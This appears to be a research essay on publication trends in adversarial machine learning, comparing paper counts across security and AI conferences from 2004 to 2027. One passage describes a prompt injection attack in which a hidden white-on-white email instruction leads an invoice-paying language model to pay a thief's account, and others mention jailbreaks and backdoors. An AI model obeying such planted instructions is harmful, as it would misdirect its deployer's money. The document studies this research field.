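Nobody seems to have published a count of adversarial machine learning papers by conference and year, starting in 2004, which would show directly whether the field left the security conferences. Some existing counts track the size of the whole field without recording venues, and others record venues only for a sample of papers or for a few years. These counts show that the main security conferences published more of this work in 2021 than in 2019, but not what share of it they published before 2014.

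### Totals for the whole field

In the 2018 keynote, Evans showed a chart of the number of papers on "adversarial examples" in Google Scholar for each year from 2013. The projection for 2018 was 1,241.5, calculated by scaling the 483 papers counted by 22 May to a full year. The 2017 figure was probably 675, which would make the projected increase about 84%.

A search like this measures the spread of a phrase as well as the growth of a subject. The phrase dates from the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Earlier papers on spam filters and malware detectors used other words, such as "evasion" and "mimicry", so the search would miss most of them, and the chart would start near zero in 2013 regardless of how much research was done in 2012. Google Scholar may also have included papers that only mention the phrase in passing.

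In late 2019, Carlini said a running list of all papers on adversarial examples had more than 1,000 entries. The list, which covers arXiv, had 13,697 when Carlini stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. It grew by an average of about six papers a day between those dates.

A research group at Waseda University in Tokyo has continued Carlini's list with a linear classifier, a program much like a simple spam filter that adds up a weight for each word. The group trained it on the original list, and it keeps every paper that scores at least 40%. In tests, it ranked a paper from that list above one from outside it 99.8% of the time. The Waseda version gained 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, about eight a day.

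Even at that accuracy, misclassified papers could noticeably inflate the count, because unrelated papers vastly outnumber relevant ones. If 20,000 unrelated papers go online in a month and one in a thousand scores above the cut-off, they would add 20 papers to a monthly total of about 240. Some entries do look out of place, such as a paper on using machine learning to detect SQL injection, an ordinary attack on databases, which scored 73%. The increase from six papers a day to eight may therefore come partly from the change of method.

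The program may also miss papers on newer kinds of attack. Of the 226 papers it selected for August 2026, 40 scored 90% or more. None of those 40 has "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" in its title, although several lower-scoring papers do. A classifier trained mostly on older papers would probably score such papers lower, and some may fall below 40%.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, uses a broader definition of the field. For 2019 to 2024, it found 8,984 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning with at least one author in China (27% of the world total) and 6,064 with at least one in the United States (18%). The world total is therefore about 33,000, more than twice as long as Carlini's whole list.

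China's annual output roughly doubled over those years and India's grew almost fivefold, while U.S. output fell by 9%. Accounts of the move from one set of conferences to another usually cover a few dozen researchers, mostly in the United States and Europe, and so omit most of the growth since 2019.

None of these totals include publication venues. A list of preprints can also put a paper in the wrong year. For example, the 2013 evasion paper by Biggio and colleagues appeared on arXiv four years after it was published.

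### What security surveys cite

Zhang's count records publication venues. It draws on 16 surveys, all of them "systematization of knowledge" papers. Security conferences invite this type of paper, in which researchers organise and assess existing literature. Zhang labelled each work cited in the surveys as an attack, a defence or neither, according to its main contribution.

After removing duplicates, Zhang had 1,162 attack and defence papers. Of these, 629 (54%) came from AI venues and 279 (24%) from security venues. The remaining 254 were preprints or came from other venues.

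Zhang acknowledges that this sample of citations reflects how the surveys' authors see the field and doesn't directly measure what the field produces. The sample also combines all years, so the same totals could come from a steady ratio of about two to one since 2014, or from a lead for the security venues that later disappeared. Zhang's paper analyses year and venue separately, but the published data include both for every paper, so somebody could combine them fairly easily.

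The choice of surveys also affects the result. Two of the 16 surveys supplied 358 of the 1,350 citations of attack and defence papers, counted before Zhang removed duplicates. One covers certified robustness, meaning proofs like those of Wong and Kolter, and cites 162 defences. The other covers black-box attacks and cites 172 attacks. Deep learning conferences published much of the best-known work on proofs, so these two surveys probably inflate the AI total. Seven of the other surveys are about stealing models or private data and have little to do with evasion or poisoning.

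Zhang's main interest was the balance between attacks and defences, which differs greatly between conferences.

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
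| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | General AI | 0.71 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

Zhang infers that security conferences favour attacks, while the main machine learning conferences are more open to defences. Reviewing habits could explain this. Defences are often new ways of training a network, which machine learning reviewers are used to judging, and attacks expose flaws, which security reviewers look for. The computer vision conferences don't fit this explanation, since they are AI venues but have the highest ratios of attacks to defences. Those ratios may rest on very few defence papers. ECCV's could come from 17 attacks and one defence.

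The survey of certified robustness could account for much of the contrast between security and AI venues. AI venues had 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers, a ratio of 1.12, compared with 2.10 at security venues. If AI venues published all 162 defences in that survey and no other survey cited them, removing the survey would leave AI venues with 135 defences and at least 313 attacks. The ratio would then be 2.3 or more, and the difference from security venues would disappear. This is an extreme case, but the larger share of defences at machine learning conferences may reflect the popularity of one topic there. The security conferences' lean towards attacks is better established, because a separate study of their proceedings also found it.

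### The four main security conferences, 2019–2021

That study is by Apruzzese and colleagues, who collected the case studies of Facebook and the phishing contest. They also went through all 1,549 papers in the 2019, 2020 and 2021 proceedings of the four main security conferences. They identified 131 candidates from session names, titles and abstracts, then read these and kept the 88 that presented an attack on a machine learning system or a defence against one. Two of the researchers reviewed each of the 88 papers separately and then compared their answers.

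| Year | Papers in the four proceedings | Papers on attacks on machine learning or defences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 435 | 23 | 5.3% |
| 2020 | 470 | 24 | 5.1% |
| 2021 | 644 | 41 | 6.4% |

The number of relevant papers rose by 78% in two years, while the proceedings as a whole grew by 48%. There were so few relevant papers that the small rise in their share could be chance, but their number should have fallen if researchers had been abandoning the security conferences. The true numbers are higher because Apruzzese and colleagues left out work on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

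These 88 papers are a tiny part of the literature. The Georgetown figures imply about 5,500 articles a year worldwide, while the four conferences published an average of 29 a year, or roughly one in 190. Most papers on adversarial machine learning therefore appear outside the leading security conferences, and very likely outside the leading deep learning ones too. Those conferences matter because other researchers read and imitate the papers they publish.

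Apruzzese and colleagues classified 64 of the 88 papers as attacks and 24 as defences. This ratio of 2.7 attacks per defence is within the range Zhang found for the same four conferences.

- 89% considered only deep learning.
- 63% ran experiments on images.
- 52% were about evasion.
- 5%, or about four papers, dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

These figures are the best evidence that the problem changed even at conferences that kept publishing on it. By 2019, a security conference paper on attacking machine learning most likely described an attack on a deep network that classifies images, rather than a spam filter or malware detector. About 80% of the papers used standard benchmark datasets, which in 2019 were typically MNIST and CIFAR. Only two of the 88 covered no deep networks, and one of those was the study of Android malware by Pierazzi and colleagues.

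The spread of deep learning explains part of this. More products relied on deep networks in 2019 than in 2010, so security researchers had good reason to attack them. But many detectors of malware and fraud still used simpler models. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that decision trees have no gradients, so results for deep networks may not apply to trees. The spread of deep learning can't explain why so few of the papers dealt with criminals' usual targets, since deep networks can examine files and web pages too.

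A bigger weakness is that nobody has reviewed the security conference proceedings of 2004 to 2013 in the same way, so the comparison sets 88 systematically chosen papers against a handful of famous ones. Any unremarkable image-recognition papers that security conferences published in those years would be missing from histories of the subject. Experiments on images can also address real security problems, such as fooling a face-recognition camera.

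The shift towards images may have started to reverse by 2021. The share of papers using images fell from more than 75% in 2019 to about half in 2021. Researchers had moved on to speech recognition, which few papers had covered in 2019, and to newer subjects such as graphs and games. In 2021 the IEEE Symposium had whole sessions on particular kinds of attack, including one on speech recognition.

The share of papers on poisoning also rose, especially in 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that this happened because Kumar and colleagues had reported in 2020, after interviews at 28 organisations, that companies worried most about poisoning. A study that small seems unlikely to have had so much influence. The earlier success of backdoor attacks on deep networks is a likelier cause, since it gave researchers a method to extend.

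Security researchers also kept some of their own habits. The share of papers that measured in some way what an attack or defence required or sacrificed rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in the following two years. These papers mostly counted queries or lost accuracy and left out people's working time. Two included estimates of what their queries would cost at commercial prices, which came to a few dollars.

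Some attacks succeeded without making the model err. Xiao and colleagues exploited the step that prepares a picture for the network, so that the picture showed something different afterwards. The network then correctly labelled the altered picture. Ben Nassi and colleagues made real cars stop by showing them flat images of people. The cars' software recognised a human outline, as its designers intended. Such attacks fall outside a contest over changes within ε, because robust accuracy measures only the network's mistakes.

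Papers published at security conferences were not always clear about what their attackers knew. Shan and colleagues used "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the model except its training data, while Hui and colleagues called almost the same attacker "grey-box". In another paper, the same sentence describes the attacker as having no access to the model and as able to send it queries.

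### Language models and the security conferences since 2023

In 2022, Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot, who had worked together on the pixel-pair attack and defensive distillation, tried to bring security and deep learning researchers together at one conference. In the call for papers, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) described the aim of the first SaTML as a "unified, coherent scientific community" that builds trustworthy systems. The conference met in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023.

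SaTML drew on both security and machine learning conferences. The IEEE listing for its first meeting includes a call for systematization papers, a security tradition. Its topics include forensic analysis, as well as fairness and interpretability, which are more common at machine learning conferences. Three of the 16 surveys in Zhang's sample appeared at SaTML.

SaTML has had some influence on the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Papernot became a programme chair of the Symposium for 2026 and 2027, and the Symposium adapted its 2027 rules on authors' use of generative AI from SaTML's. This shows that some of the same people run both conferences, but not that researchers at ICLR have started to read security papers. A joint conference could also draw papers away from the older security and deep learning venues, which would make both groups look smaller in later counts.

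Submissions to NDSS rose 89%, from 694 in 2024 to 1,311 in 2025, and AI security was the most popular topic, according to the NDSS Symposium's *NDSS’25 Insights*. Christina Pöpper, who co-chaired the programme and wrote the article, attributes the topic's popularity to generative AI. The article does not give the number of submissions by topic, so how much of the increase came from AI is unclear.

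Pöpper suspects that much of the increase had another cause. A Chinese ranking had just promoted NDSS to its top tier, which seems to have brought in many more papers from China. The two causes may overlap, because China is the largest producer of research on adversarial machine learning, and the new ranking may have sent some of that research to a security conference. Adversarial machine learning didn't have the highest acceptance rate at the conference, and Pöpper suggests that the papers varied in quality.

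Language models suit security conferences better than altered photographs did, because it is easier to say who would attack them and why. If a company uses a language model to read its mail and pay invoices, a thief could e-mail it an instruction to pay a different account, hidden in white text on a white background. This attack is called prompt injection. The thief has a motive, can reach the system by e-mail, and doesn't need the model's gradients. Realizability is hardly a problem, because the attack is already a real message. Gilmer and colleagues had found no comparable attacker for unnoticeable changes to pictures.

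The same attack fits poorly into the framework that made altered images a popular topic at deep learning conferences. The thief can write anything, so there is no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an image may be changed. The same is true of the jailbreaks that Rando and colleagues discussed. Reviewers at security conferences are used to judging such open-ended attacks one system at a time.

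No one has yet tested this argument about fit by counting papers. Plenty of work on jailbreaks and prompt injection also appears at machine learning conferences, where language models are the main subject. The surge at NDSS could mean that security conferences are publishing a growing share of the work on attacks, or just that nearly every computer science conference now receives more papers about language models.

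USENIX has responded to the influx by specifying which machine learning papers it will accept. Its call for papers for the 2026 Security Symposium has separate topics for the security and the privacy of machine learning, and USENIX tells authors to read a section of rules "to prevent desk rejection" (rejection without review). Papers on machine learning must matter to people who work on the security of computer systems in general. They must also include a threat model that covers the attackers, which parts of the system they can attack, how practical the attack is, and how general it is.

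The USENIX rules for 2027 list prompt injection and jailbreaks as suitable subjects, alongside adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors. The accepted papers that USENIX uses to explain its categories include a benchmark of prompt injection attacks and defences.

Under these rules, a paper that only raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would need to describe who is attacking and how, which is the question Dalvi and colleagues started from in 2004. However, the rules don't require the experiments to match the description. An author can describe a criminal in the introduction and then test the method on the usual benchmark, and the confused descriptions of attackers in the 88 earlier papers suggest that some will. Reviewers have to catch the mismatch, and they have more and more papers to read. At NDSS in 2025, 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews, about 22 each.

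The other large security conferences are also under pressure. According to the IEEE call for the 2027 Symposium, the number of accepted papers keeps growing "substantially each year", and talks are limited to around five to seven minutes. IEEE allows each author six submissions per cycle, and USENIX allowed seven for 2026. Neither call gives numbers by topic, so it isn't clear from them how much of the growth comes from papers on attacks on AI.
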